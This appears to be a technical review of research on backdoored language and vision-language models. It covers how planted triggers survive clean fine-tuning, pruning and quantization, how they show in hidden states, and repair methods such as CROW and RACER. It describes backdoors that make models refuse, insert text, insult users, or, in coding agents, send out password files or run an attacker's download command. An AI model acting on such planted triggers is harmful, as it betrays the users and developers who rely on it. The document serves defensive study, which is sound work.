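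Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give a version for the whole model. Let $L_{bd}$ be the loss on triggered inputs paired with the attacker's output, so that a low value means a strong backdoor. After one step of clean training,

$$L_{bd}(\theta') \approx L_{bd}(\theta) - \eta\, G_{bd}^\top G_{cl}$$

where $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights before and after the step, and $G_{bd}$ and $G_{cl}$ are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss. Clean training weakens the backdoor only if the two gradients conflict, which makes their product negative. If they are unrelated, the backdoor stays about as strong as it was, however much the model improves at its ordinary work. The approximation covers a single small step, and the gradients can change over a long run.

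A shortage of clean examples doesn't fully explain why backdoors survive fine-tuning. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) tracks the clean and backdoor losses while fine-tuning classifiers with four different backdoors on all the available clean data. Ordinary fine-tuning failed to move the models out of the region where the backdoor loss is low.

### Results on multimodal models

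Wei and colleagues ran the broadest test on multimodal models, applying all four remedies to 36 backdoored models. These combined three base models (LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B), six triggers and two objectives (refusal and inserted text). Both kinds of fine-tuning used the same 100 clean examples. Their fine-pruning is a simplified version that zeroes the smaller half of the weights and then fine-tunes, so it doesn't test whether removing idle neurons works.

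The table gives the average attack success rate for the 18 backdoors with image triggers and the 18 with text or combined triggers. The last two columns show what each remedy did to three healthy models, from the worst result to the best.

| Remedy | ASR, image triggers (%) | ASR, text and combined triggers (%) | Change in VQA accuracy (points) | Change in CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3 | 99.9 | – | – |
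| Clean fine-tuning | 72.7 | 99.8 | +0.5 to +2.2 | +1.3 to +14.0 |
| Fine-pruning | 53.7 | 94.8 | −0.5 to +2.0 | +4.6 to +15.1 |
| Magnitude pruning | 13.6 | 24.2 | −15.6 to −9.6 | −108.6 to −21.2 |
| 4-bit quantization | 84.2 | 99.4 | −36.2 to 0.0 | −108.3 to −2.6 |

Clean fine-tuning did almost nothing against triggers that included text. The backdoor still worked every time in 16 of those 18 models, and at least 98% of the time in the other two. In Qwen2.5-VL with a trigger word and inserted text, training made the captions more like the reference ones, raising CIDEr from 88.4 to 99.0, but the attack success rate stayed at 100%, as one would expect if the two gradients were nearly unrelated.

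The averages for image triggers combine very different results. In Qwen2-VL, fine-tuning cut the success rate from 97.6% to 1.6% for a patch trigger that makes the model insert text, but a blended-image trigger that causes refusals still worked 97.6% of the time. In Qwen2.5-VL, no image backdoor's success rate fell below 89%.

In LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, the success rate of text-insertion attacks always fell further than that of refusal attacks when the trigger was in the image. One possible reason is that clean examples end when the answer is complete, so training on them may teach the model to stop there instead of adding the attacker's sentence. Clean examples don't train the model as directly against refusing when a trigger is present.

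Results for image triggers also differ between papers. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* that clean fine-tuning eliminated a blended trigger in LLaVA-1.5 but left a patch trigger working 99.4% of the time. When they tried fine-pruning on backdoors in the projector, all with image triggers, the attacks still succeeded 0.8% to 34.0% of the time in LLaVA-1.5 and 0.7% to 58.0% in Qwen3-VL. They note that such general repair methods were developed mainly for image classifiers, and that applying them to a projector can disturb the match between image features and language.

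With the same 100 clean examples, RACER, the method Wei and colleagues propose, reduced the average attack success rate across all 36 models to 1.1%, so the small size of the clean set does not by itself make repair impossible.

### Damage that looks like removal

Magnitude pruning was the only one of the four that lowered attack success substantially for every type of trigger. But it also reduced the backdoored models' VQA accuracy, by an average of 13.1 points in LLaVA-1.5 and at least 9.4 in the other two. Average CIDEr in Qwen2-VL fell from 111.1 to 20.2.

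A model this damaged may fail to produce the attacker's text for the same reason that it fails to produce good captions. The fine-pruning results suggest that this is often what happened, because fine-tuning the pruned models on clean examples brought many backdoors back. These are the attack success rates for four of the refusal backdoors, in per cent:

| Model and trigger | No repair | After pruning | After pruning and clean fine-tuning |
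|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, fixed sentence | 100.0 | 17.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2-VL, fixed sentence | 100.0 | 9.2 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2-VL, blended image | 100.0 | 0.0 | 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, blended image | 100.0 | 0.0 | 98.8 |

The 100 clean examples contained no triggers, so they can't have retaught the models these backdoors. The link between trigger and refusal must have survived the pruning, and the models only had to recover their general abilities before they could act on it again. If a defender had pruned one of these models, seen an attack success rate of zero and then fine-tuned it to restore its quality, the backdoor would have worked again.

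Quantization ruined Qwen2-VL without disabling the backdoor. Average CIDEr, a measure of caption quality, fell from 111.1 to 4.5, yet the attacks still succeeded 80% of the time, and at least 98.4% of the time with text and combined triggers. Such a severe loss of quality seems particular to Qwen2-VL. In models without backdoors, quantization lowered VQA accuracy by only 3.0 points for LLaVA-1.5 and not at all for Qwen2.5-VL. When those two models did have backdoors, quantization did little to weaken them.

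A backdoor can evidently withstand changes to a model better than much of what the model has learned. The poisoned examples train the model to produce a fixed sentence with near certainty, which is much easier than producing a good caption, so moderate rounding errors from quantization may not be enough to change the output. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, the paper behind OrthoPurify, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that clean fine-tuning and three pruning methods left at least 93% of the backdoor's measured strength in the weight update.

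### Longer clean training

A defender with more than one hundred clean examples can weaken a backdoor further. Zhan and colleagues planted backdoors in three text-only coding models, so that a comment in the code made the model send out a file of passwords and keys. After 3,000 steps of training on successful, clean coding sessions, attack success fell from 100% to 8% in the model with 3 billion weights, 20% in the one with 7 billion and 7% in the one with 30 billion.

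So enough clean training can weaken even a text trigger. It didn't remove the backdoor completely, though, and further training on the same data still left some of it in the 7-billion-parameter model. After another stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models for solving coding tasks, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%. Each figure comes from 100 triggered inputs, so changes of about one percentage point mean little.

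Backdoors planted earlier in training can survive much more clean training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the data used for pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of web text. They trained text-only Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into command-line agents, through fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, training on about 9,400 pairs of better and worse responses, and reinforcement learning on 200 tasks.

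The trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing the word "anthropic", and the target was a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. In the largest model, with 4 billion weights, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts after all the clean training. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 sampled responses contained the command. Counting each response separately, the rate was 50.9%. The per-prompt rate makes sense for an agent that encounters the trigger many times, but it isn't comparable with the attack success rates that Wei and colleagues report. A trigger made of rare characters succeeded much less often, on 10.5% of prompts and in 1.8% of responses.

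Clean fine-tuning made the path backdoor more active. Its success rate rose from 30.2% straight after pretraining to 92.0% after fine-tuning, again counting a trial as a success if any of 32 responses succeeded. Hu and colleagues attribute the low starting figure to the model not yet being able to handle the conversation format used in the test. Clean fine-tuning trained it on that format, which let it act on what it had learned from the poisoned documents.

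The form of those documents made a large difference. The successful ones stated the link between the path and the command as a fact, in ordinary prose such as a note about a software change. When the documents instead showed sample conversations with the attacker's response, the attack succeeded on only 3.2% of prompts after the same clean training. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations can overwrite a habit of responding in a certain way but do not correct a false belief.

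None of this clean training was designed as a repair, and none of the models could process images. The result still matters for multimodal models because developers usually build them on a pretrained language model, which could already contain a backdoor. Hu and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the training that adds vision.

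## Where does a backdoor show in the model's hidden states?

When a trigger activates a backdoor, the model's hidden states seem to change direction unusually sharply from one layer to the next. In multimodal models, this happens mostly among the tokens that carry the trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger could target these changes when repairing the model. But the evidence comes from only a few models, the two main studies disagree about which layers are affected, and neither has shown that the changes cause the attacker's output.

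### Measuring change between layers

A hidden state can be pictured as an arrow with a length and a direction. Layer-wise inconsistency measures how far the arrow turns between adjacent layers:

$$I_t^{(l)} = 1 - \cos\big(H_t^{(l)}, H_t^{(l+1)}\big)$$

If the direction stays the same, the inconsistency is 0. A turn of 20 degrees has a cosine of about 0.94, which gives an inconsistency of about 0.06. A turn of 60 degrees gives 0.5, a right angle gives 1, and a complete reversal gives 2. A 60-degree turn counts about eight times as much as a 20-degree turn, so a few sharp turns can outweigh many slight ones. The vector's length has no effect, so a layer that only doubled every number in a hidden state would score 0.

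Models without a backdoor also rotate their hidden states as part of processing an input, so a large rotation is suspicious only when compared with a baseline.

### The trace in a text-only model

In *CROW*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) compared clean and backdoored versions of Llama-2-7B, a text-only model, on ordinary instructions and on instructions containing the trigger word "BadMagic". The clean model is needed because a nonsense word might disturb any model.

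The trigger barely affected how hidden states changed between layers in the clean model, but it caused large disruptions in the early to middle layers of the backdoored model. This happened both with a backdoor that made the model insult the user and with one that made it refuse.

Min and colleagues suggest that the cause is overfitting. Their attack used 500 poisoned instructions, less than 1% of the training set, which all paired the same trigger with the same response. On this view, the model memorises a shortcut from trigger to response, which disturbs the normally smooth progression of hidden states from layer to layer.

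They also explain how a small disturbance could grow. If a trigger changes the input vectors by $\delta H^{(0)}$, the change after layer $l$ is approximately

$$\delta H^{(l)} = J^{(l)} J^{(l-1)} \cdots J^{(1)}\, \delta H^{(0)}$$

where $J^{(k)}$ describes how layer $k$ responds to a small change in its input. If each of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers enlarged the change by 10%, it would end up about 21 times as large. But this applies to any change in the input, including an ordinary word that ought to alter the answer. It also suggests that the disturbance should grow with depth, which doesn't sit easily with a disruption in the early to middle layers. The overfitting explanation is plausible, but the comparison of clean and backdoored models doesn't test it.

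### Visual tokens and text tokens

Wei and colleagues asked where in a multimodal sequence the disturbance occurs. They calculated how much the visual tokens and the text tokens each contribute to the average inconsistency:

$$C_A^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{t \in A} I_t^{(l)}$$

Here $A$ is either the visual tokens or the text tokens, and $|S|$ is the total number of visual and text tokens. They measured these contributions on 250 pairs of inputs, one with the trigger and one without, and took the difference. They repeated the measurement on a control model trained on the same clean data without the poisoned examples.

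In LLaVA-1.5 with a patch trigger and a refusal backdoor, the extra inconsistency came almost entirely from the visual tokens. In Qwen2.5-VL with the trigger word "BadMagic" and the same objective, the backdoored model differed from the control on the text tokens but hardly at all on the visual ones. In both cases, the backdoored and control models were similar in the shallow and middle layers and differed mainly in the deep ones.

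Part of this pattern would occur whatever the backdoor did. These models usually place the image before the question, and each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a trigger word in the question can't change the hidden state of any visual token.

The near-zero text contribution for the patch is also weak evidence, because there are so few text tokens. With 576 visual tokens and a 40-token question, raising the inconsistency of every text token by 0.1 would raise the overall average by only 0.006, while the same rise in every visual token would raise it by 0.094. Every trigger has to influence the position where the answer begins to work, but even a complete reversal there would add only 0.003.

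The backdoored models differed from the controls on identical inputs. LLaVA-1.5 differed in how it processed the visual tokens of a patched image, and Qwen2.5-VL differed in how it processed the text tokens.

### Early layers or deep layers?

Wei and colleagues cite *CROW* among earlier work linking deep layers to the model's output. But in that paper, Min and colleagues saw the disruption in early to middle layers, with the largest reported gap between the input vectors and the first layer.

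Training might explain this difference. Min and colleagues poisoned less than 1% of their data, while Wei and colleagues poisoned 15% and trained a projector along with the language model. Neither study varied these settings to see whether the disturbance moved. The choice of trigger and objective can't explain the difference, since both studies include a refusal backdoor triggered by "BadMagic".

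Averaging hidden states over tokens may also affect where the backdoor shows. A text-only instruction can be a few dozen tokens long, so the trigger's tokens make up a noticeable share of the average. In a multimodal sequence, hundreds of visual tokens dilute them. An early disturbance confined to the trigger word could therefore be obvious in Llama-2-7B but nearly invisible in Qwen2.5-VL.

Or both studies may be right about different stages of the same process. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traced a backdoor through a text-only model with 8 billion weights and 32 layers. The backdoor's trigger is a three-word Latin phrase, split into nine tokens, that makes the model continue in French instead of English. Attention heads in roughly the fourth to eighth layers gathered information about the phrase into the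 last position. The middle layers carried that information forward, and most of its conversion into French output happened in the final layer.

A backdoor could then disturb the hidden states early, when the model recognises the trigger, and again late, when it prepares the attacker's response. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) also found triggers forming in early layers, although one German trigger in a 1-billion-weight model reached its final position only around layer 12. All these triggers switch the output language, and Kulumba and colleagues warn against assuming that other backdoors work the same way. The developers of their model planted its trigger during pretraining, whereas Min's and Wei's teams planted theirs by fine-tuning.

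In the middle stage, a layer may look normal while still carrying the backdoor. Classifiers trained to recognise French in the hidden states labelled the triggered text as English through much of the model, even though the information needed to produce French was present.

Cosine similarities are also hard to compare across layers. Kulumba and colleagues note that they tend to be inflated in late layers, where hidden states share a common direction. A substantial change there can look small, so the layer with the largest measured gap may not be the one that changes most. Comparison with a control model helps show whether a layer is abnormal but doesn't put all layers on the same scale.

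Results from repair also leave it unclear where the backdoor shows. Wei and colleagues penalised inconsistency only from a chosen layer onwards. In LLaVA-1.5, starting at layer 10, less than a third of the way through, worked best, and starting later worked less well. In the two Qwen models, starting at layer 14, 16 or 20 worked well. Including every layer gave the worst results in all three models, but the "deep" layers evidently make up much of the network.

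### Triggers with two parts

If the disturbance follows the trigger, a combined trigger should reveal which part the model uses. Wei and colleagues poisoned models with a patch and the word "BadMagic" together, then tested each part separately on 250 inputs. These are the attack success rates, in per cent:

| Model and objective | Both parts | Patch alone | Word alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, inserted text | 99.2 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
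| Qwen2-VL, inserted text | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, inserted text | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, refusal | 99.6 | 0.0 | 99.6 |
| Qwen2-VL, refusal | 100.0 | 10.4 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, refusal | 100.0 | 93.6 | 16.8 |

When the attacker's goal was to insert text, the backdoor depended entirely on the word, and the patch had no effect. When the goal was refusal, the result depended on the model. Qwen2.5-VL relied mainly on the patch. The result for Qwen2-VL was less clear, since the success rates for the word and the patch add up to 84.8%, so on some inputs the backdoor apparently needed both.

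Wei and colleagues conclude that the disturbance concentrates among the tokens carrying the features the model relies on. The two Qwen2.5-VL backdoors would test this well because they share a base model and a trigger. If Wei and colleagues are right, the disturbance should appear in the text tokens for one objective and in the visual tokens for the other. But they report profiles only for single-part triggers.

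A backdoor that needs both a trigger word and an image patch would be harder to locate. *BackdoorVLM* produced one in Qwen2.5-VL by including training examples with only half the trigger. The resulting refusal backdoor worked 93.6% of the time with both parts, 9.8% with the word alone and never with the patch alone. Only positions after both parts can combine them, so if the image comes first, the disturbance might show mainly in the text tokens, even though the attack can't work without the patch.

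The location of a disturbance is also weak evidence of how the attacker planted the backdoor. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *Under the Skin* that an attacker can use a specially constructed image to activate a backdoor planted through text.

### Does the disturbance cause the attack?

Wei and colleagues profile only three of their 36 backdoored models in detail. These are the two refusal cases and a text-insertion backdoor in LLaVA-1.5 with a periodic image trigger. None is a Qwen2-VL model, and only one has a text trigger.

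The comparison with the control model shows that the trigger doesn't disturb every model equally. But on a triggered input, the backdoored model is about to refuse while the control is about to answer, so some of the difference in the text tokens' hidden states could come from preparing a refusal. That part of the difference might also appear when a healthy model refuses a harmful request. Comparing the backdoored model with such a model would help separate the effect of the backdoor from the effect of refusing.

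The disturbance that the final layer adds to visual tokens can't contribute to the attack, because no later layer can carry it to the end of the sequence, where it could affect the answer.

Repair gives somewhat better evidence that the disturbance causes the attack. In the two refusal cases, RACER removed the backdoor and brought the deep-layer profile much closer to the control's. Weaker versions of the method left the backdoor and much of the disturbance in place. But these methods train the model to reduce inconsistency, so they would be expected to shrink the disturbance whether or not it caused the attack. They also change many weights at once, so some other effect of the training could have disabled the backdoor. Wei and colleagues say only that a reduced disturbance accompanies successful repair.

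A causal test would change one internal quantity, leave everything else alone and check whether the attack still works. *BadEngram* (2026) reports such tests on a small text model that looks up stored vectors and uses gates to control how much they affect the output. Restoring the clean model's gate values in the attacked model lowered the attack's success rate only from 96.6% to 95.1%, so the changes to the gates hardly mattered. The attack depended on the retrieved vectors, and replacing them with clean ones cut its success rate to 0.15% or less.

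Kulumba and colleagues ran a similar test on hidden states. They replaced the state at the last position, one layer at a time, with the state from a run in which they had destroyed the trigger. When they destroyed it by substituting common words, replacing the state removed about 95% of the trigger's effect at each layer tested. They also ran the nine trigger tokens in random order to check that the effect came from the phrase and not just from unusual tokens. The model preferred French on 98% of prompts with the real trigger and 12% with the scrambled one.

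The results depended on how the researchers destroyed the trigger. Random noise often made the model output repeated characters or fragments of code, and researchers can learn little about a backdoor from an attack that fails because the model is broken. They also ran the reverse test, putting the original state back at layer 3 after destroying the trigger. This restored 47% of the effect when they had destroyed the trigger with common words, but only 1% when they had used noise.

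Researchers could run LLaVA-1.5 on the same photograph with and without the trigger patch. Because the patch doesn't change the number of tokens, they could then replace the visual tokens' hidden states at one layer of the patched run with those from the unpatched run, and repeat this for every layer and for the text tokens. If the attack stopped, they would need to check that the model still answered the question correctly. They should also insert states from the patched run into the unpatched run to see whether the refusal appears. The closest existing test on multimodal models is an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which blocked a backdoor while leaving the trigger's pixels in place, but it changed attention rather than the direction of the hidden states.

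Even this would show only which hidden states carry the backdoor. To test whether a backdoor needs the sharp turns, researchers could plant one while penalising inconsistency on triggered inputs. If the attack still worked with smooth changes between layers, the sharp turns would be an unnecessary side effect of ordinary poisoning.

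## How does adversarial fine-tuning repair hidden states?

Adversarial fine-tuning repeats two steps. The defender searches for a small change to the model's input vectors that makes its hidden states turn as sharply as possible between layers. The defender then adjusts the weights so that the hidden states turn less despite this change, while ordinary training on clean examples preserves the model's answers. Neither step requires a trigger. Wei and colleagues' method, RACER, used this approach with 100 clean examples to remove nearly all of 36 backdoors. However, RACER depends on settings that are hard to choose without knowing any triggers, and its success isn't fully explained.

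### CROW, the text-only original

Min and colleagues developed CROW for text-only models. For each clean example, it averages the layer-wise inconsistency over all tokens and all pairs of adjacent layers. Call this average $L_{\text{cons}}$. CROW then changes the input vectors in a single step:

$$H_{\text{adv}}^{(0)} = H^{(0)} + \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{H^{(0)}} L_{\text{cons}}\big)$$

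Here $H^{(0)}$ contains the vectors that enter the first layer, one per token. The gradient $\nabla$ describes how the inconsistency would respond to a small change in each number in these vectors. CROW uses only the gradient's sign, so every number moves up or down by the same amount, $\epsilon$. The altered vectors stand in for the trigger, which the defender doesn't know, and don't correspond to any real sentence.

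CROW runs the model on the changed vectors, calculates the inconsistency again and updates the weights to minimise

$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + \alpha L_{\text{cons}}^{\text{adv}}$$

where $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary language loss on the unchanged example, $L_{\text{cons}}^{\text{adv}}$ is the inconsistency on the changed one, and $\alpha$ is the consistency weight. The language loss is essential. A model whose layers passed every vector on unchanged would have no inconsistency at all, but it would also be useless.

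With 100 clean instructions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the repair took less than four minutes on one graphics processor. In Llama-2-7B, it cut the success rate of a backdoor that makes the model insult the user from 65.0% to 0.53%. For a refusal backdoor with the same trigger word, the success rate fell from 94.5% to 19.63%, and to below 3% when the researchers raised the consistency weight by one. Across five kinds of text trigger, refusal backdoors worked 4.7% of the time on average after CROW, compared with 66.4% after clean fine-tuning on the same number of examples.

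Fine-tuning with the penalty left the models less helpful than clean fine-tuning did. Min and colleagues measured helpfulness with MT-Bench, in which another language model scores answers to a set of questions out of 10. The model with the insult backdoor scored 2.72 before repair, 3.80 after CROW and 5.35 after clean fine-tuning. The scores were closer for the refusal backdoor, at 4.35 before repair, 4.15 after CROW and 4.65 after clean fine-tuning.

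The artificial perturbation matters more for some backdoors than for others. Penalising inconsistency only on unperturbed inputs still cut the insult backdoor's success rate to 1.59%, but the refusal backdoor still succeeded 48.97% of the time. Another version, which ignored the layers and only trained the model to treat the original and perturbed input vectors alike, left the refusal backdoor working 98% of the time.

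Min and colleagues argue that CROW works by stopping small disturbances from growing. If each of 32 layers enlarged a disturbance by only 1%, it would end up 1.4 times as large. But the consistency loss ignores the length of hidden states, so it wouldn't penalise a layer that doubled every hidden state and any disturbance with it. They say that normalisation keeps the length nearly constant. Llama-2, however, normalises the copy of a hidden state that each part of a layer takes as input, so the hidden state itself can still grow. The argument makes the method plausible but doesn't prove that it limits disturbances.

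### Where CROW fails

CROW has done much worse against jailbreak backdoors, which make a model comply with harmful requests. Huo, Jiang and colleagues tested it in *LoRA-Patch* (2026) with five kinds of trigger on three text-only models. CROW changed the average attack success rate from 76.8% to 74.6% in Llama-3-8B, from 73.7% to 71.7% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 78.2% to 78.6% in Mistral-7B. One of the researchers also worked on CROW, so a faulty implementation is less likely.

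*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi et al., 2026) reports similar results for CROW on Llama-3.1-8B with a stronger consistency weight of 10. When the trigger was a random string, the backdoor still worked 75.8% of the time, down from 83.8%. The success rate fell from 92.9% to 90.9% when the trigger was a request written in the style of Shakespeare, and from 77.8% to 76.8% when it was a particular sentence structure. Each rate comes from 99 prompts, so the last two drops amount to two prompts and one prompt.

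These failures may occur because a jailbroken answer is fluent and cooperative, like the answers a model gives to harmless requests, so producing one may not require the hidden states to change direction unusually sharply. CROW's clean examples also do little to train the model to refuse harmful requests again. In the same experiments, ordinary fine-tuning on refusals of harmful requests worked better than CROW against all three triggers, leaving attack success rates of 57.6%, 87.9% and 24.2%.

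CROW is also weak against backdoors that slant a model's opinions. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that it was generally less effective against them than CleanGen, a defence that checks each generated word against a second model. CROW also tended to lower scores on a test of general knowledge more than CleanGen did.

An earlier method, *BEEAR* (2024), looks for a perturbation to the hidden states at one intermediate layer that makes the model behave harmfully, then trains the model to behave safely despite it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the method relies on different triggers moving hidden states in roughly the same direction.

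The defender therefore has to know what kind of behaviour to look for, and even then the results can be poor. When Iwahana and colleagues tried BEEAR, the random-string trigger's success rate fell to 8.1%, but the model's MT-Bench score also fell, from 5.30 to 1.59. The Shakespeare trigger still worked 58.6% of the time. CROW and RACER search for inconsistency instead, so a defender can use them without guessing what the attacker wanted.

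### Giving text tokens more weight

CROW averages over the whole sequence, so in a multimodal model the many visual tokens would dilute a disturbance in the question. RACER averages over the image and the text separately. Separating them requires no information about the backdoor, because an image always occupies the same positions in LLaVA-1.5, and the Qwen models mark where an image starts and ends.

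For each pair of adjacent layers, RACER calculates

$$I_{\text{RA}}^{(l)} = w_v \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{t \in V} I_t^{(l)} + w_t \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} I_t^{(l)}$$

where $V$ is the set of visual tokens, $T$ is the set of text tokens, and $|V|$ and $|T|$ are their sizes. $I_t^{(l)}$ is the layer-wise inconsistency of token $t$. The weights $w_v$ and $w_t$ determine how much each average counts. Wei and colleagues set $w_v$ to 1 for every model, with $w_t$ at 4 for LLaVA-1.5 and 3 for the two Qwen models.

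The table shows how the same rise in inconsistency affects each version of the measure for a sequence with 576 visual tokens and 40 text tokens.

| Tokens whose inconsistency rises by 0.10 | Whole-sequence average | Separate averages, equal weights | Separate averages, text weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All visual tokens | 0.0935 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| All text tokens | 0.0065 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

RACER's settings for LLaVA-1.5 give a disturbance in the text about 62 times the weight it would have in a simple average, but leave the weight of a disturbance in the image about the same.

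RACER also ignores the early layers, where Wei and colleagues saw little difference between backdoored and control models. It averages the measure over a window $W$ of layer pairs that runs from a chosen layer to the end:

$$L_{\text{cons}}(\theta, \delta) = \frac{1}{|W|} \sum_{l \in W} I_{\text{RA}}^{(l)}\big(H^{(0)} + \delta;\, \theta\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights and $\delta$ is the perturbation RACER adds to the input vectors. The window starts at layer 10 for LLaVA-1.5, 16 for Qwen2-VL and 14 for Qwen2.5-VL.

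### The search and the repair

The full method solves a min-max problem, in which one part of the training makes the inconsistency as large as possible and the other makes it small again:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(I,X,Y) \sim D} \Big[ L_{\text{std}}(\theta) + \alpha \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \leq \epsilon} L_{\text{cons}}(\theta, \delta) \Big]$$

Each example in the clean set $D$ has an image $I$, an instruction $X$ and a correct answer $Y$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over these examples. $L_{\text{std}}$ is the ordinary training loss, which preserves the model's normal abilities, and $\alpha$ is again the consistency weight. The condition $\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \leq \epsilon$ means that no number in the input vectors may change by more than $\epsilon$.

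The inner part, the maximisation, keeps the model's weights fixed and improves the perturbation by projected gradient steps. It starts from $\delta_0 = 0$ and repeats

$$\delta_k = \Pi\Big(\delta_{k-1} + \frac{\epsilon}{K}\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta L_{\text{cons}}(\theta, \delta_{k-1})\big)\Big)$$

for $K = 20$ steps. Each step moves every number by $\epsilon/20$ in the direction that increases the inconsistency, then recalculates the gradient. The projection $\Pi$ cuts back any change larger than $\epsilon$. With these settings it never has anything to cut, because 20 steps of $\epsilon/20$ can't add up to more than $\epsilon$.

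CROW takes a single step that moves every entry of the perturbation to the limit, $\pm\epsilon$. RACER takes several steps, so it can follow the gradient as it changes, but an entry reaches the limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout the search. RACER's perturbation is therefore often smaller than the one CROW would produce with the same $\epsilon$.

The outer minimisation holds the perturbation fixed and runs the model on the unchanged input to get $L_{\text{std}}$ and on the perturbed version to get $L_{\text{cons}}$. RACER updates the weights to reduce $L_{\text{std}} + \alpha L_{\text{cons}}$, then searches for a new perturbation for the next batch. As the model improves, the search must produce different perturbations to disturb it. The 20 search steps account for most of the extra computation compared with clean fine-tuning.

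### Results on 36 backdoors

RACER reduced the average attack success rate across the 36 backdoors from 98.6% to 1.1%. The table gives each model's average over its 12 backdoors, with VQA accuracy in per cent.

| Model | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) | VQA before | VQA after | CIDEr before | CIDEr after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 98.2 | 3.2 | 70.9 | 70.7 | 86.6 | 90.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 97.8 | 0.0 | 79.5 | 77.7 | 111.1 | 106.4 |
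| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 99.8 | 0.03 | 79.0 | 78.9 | 81.9 | 86.6 |

In 32 of the 36 models, the backdoor never worked in 250 attempts. Three of the exceptions were text-insertion backdoors in LLaVA-1.5, which still worked 20.4% of the time with a blended image, 10.4% with a rare word and 7.6% with a word and a patch together. The fourth was a refusal backdoor in Qwen2.5-VL with a patch trigger, which worked on one input out of 250 (0.4%). A backdoor with a true success rate of about 1% could also fail in all 250 attempts, so zero successes doesn't guarantee that it is gone.

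Utility changed little, but part of the gain in CIDEr probably came from training on the clean examples, which tends to raise it. Clean fine-tuning is therefore a better baseline. Over the same 12 backdoored versions of each model, it gave an average VQA accuracy of 71.9 for LLaVA-1.5, 79.2 for Qwen2-VL and 79.6 for Qwen2.5-VL. RACER's extra training lowered these averages by 0.7 to 1.5 points. For models without a backdoor, which the repair cannot help, VQA accuracy fell by about 2.5 points.

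### Which parts do the work?

Wei and colleagues started from a multimodal version of CROW, which takes one search step, averages over the whole sequence and uses every layer. They then added RACER's components. The table gives the attack success rate (%), averaged over six triggers, for inserted text (IT) and refusal (R).

| Version | LLaVA-1.5, IT | LLaVA-1.5, R | Qwen2-VL, IT | Qwen2-VL, R | Qwen2.5-VL, IT | Qwen2.5-VL, R |
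|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 97.1 | 99.3 | 98.5 | 97.1 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| Multimodal CROW | 66.3 | 94.1 | 52.7 | 74.9 | 94.9 | 98.1 |
| With 20 search steps | 66.4 | 93.3 | 52.8 | 72.1 | 89.8 | 96.7 |
| 20 steps and deep window | 64.4 | 89.8 | 50.0 | 70.1 | 87.3 | 97.9 |
| 20 steps and separate averages | 63.5 | 90.9 | 46.4 | 45.1 | 55.5 | 86.8 |
| All three, equal weights | 59.3 | 83.5 | 9.9 | 48.7 | 5.1 | 81.3 |
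| All three, more weight on text | 6.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The longer search barely helped. Combining the deep window with separate averages nearly removed the text-insertion backdoors from the two Qwen models, although neither change had come close alone. Refusal backdoors remained a problem until the researchers gave the text more weight, which cut the backdoors' success rates from 48.7–83.5% to 0–0.1%.

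Limiting RACER to the deep window of layers still matters after this change. When it used its usual text weights but included every layer, the average attack success rate was 44.2% in LLaVA-1.5, 12.6% in Qwen2-VL and 51.1% in Qwen2.5-VL.

The effect of the text weight doesn't fit neatly with the reason for separating the regions. Wei and colleagues found that an image trigger mainly disturbs visual tokens, which suggests that the visual weight should matter for those backdoors. Yet raising the text weight removed almost all the image-triggered refusals that survived in the equal-weight version. Many must have survived, because even if all three triggers containing text had still worked every time, the three image triggers would have needed average success rates of about 67% in LLaVA-1.5 and 63% in Qwen2.5-VL to produce the figures in the table.

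This may be because the answer begins after the text tokens, so stabilising those tokens might stop an image trigger from affecting the answer, wherever the largest disturbance appears. Wei and colleagues suggest more generally that the disturbances in the two regions may differ in strength and in how much they matter for the backdoor.

A simpler possibility is that the repair became stronger overall. Raising the text weight from 1 to 4 while keeping the visual weight at 1 changes the balance between image and text, but it also raises the total penalty weight from 2 to 5. Researchers could separate these effects by keeping the total constant, or by raising the visual weight instead to see whether that works equally well.

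### Was the comparison with CROW fair?

The same uncertainty affects the comparison between RACER and the multimodal version of CROW, which uses a single consistency weight. For the original CROW, Min and colleagues list a weight of 5.5 for attacks that produce insults or inserted code, and 11 for attacks that produce refusals. They acknowledge that having to tune the weight carefully is a limitation. Wei and colleagues don't give the value of $\alpha$ for either method, and they don't report trying several values for CROW.

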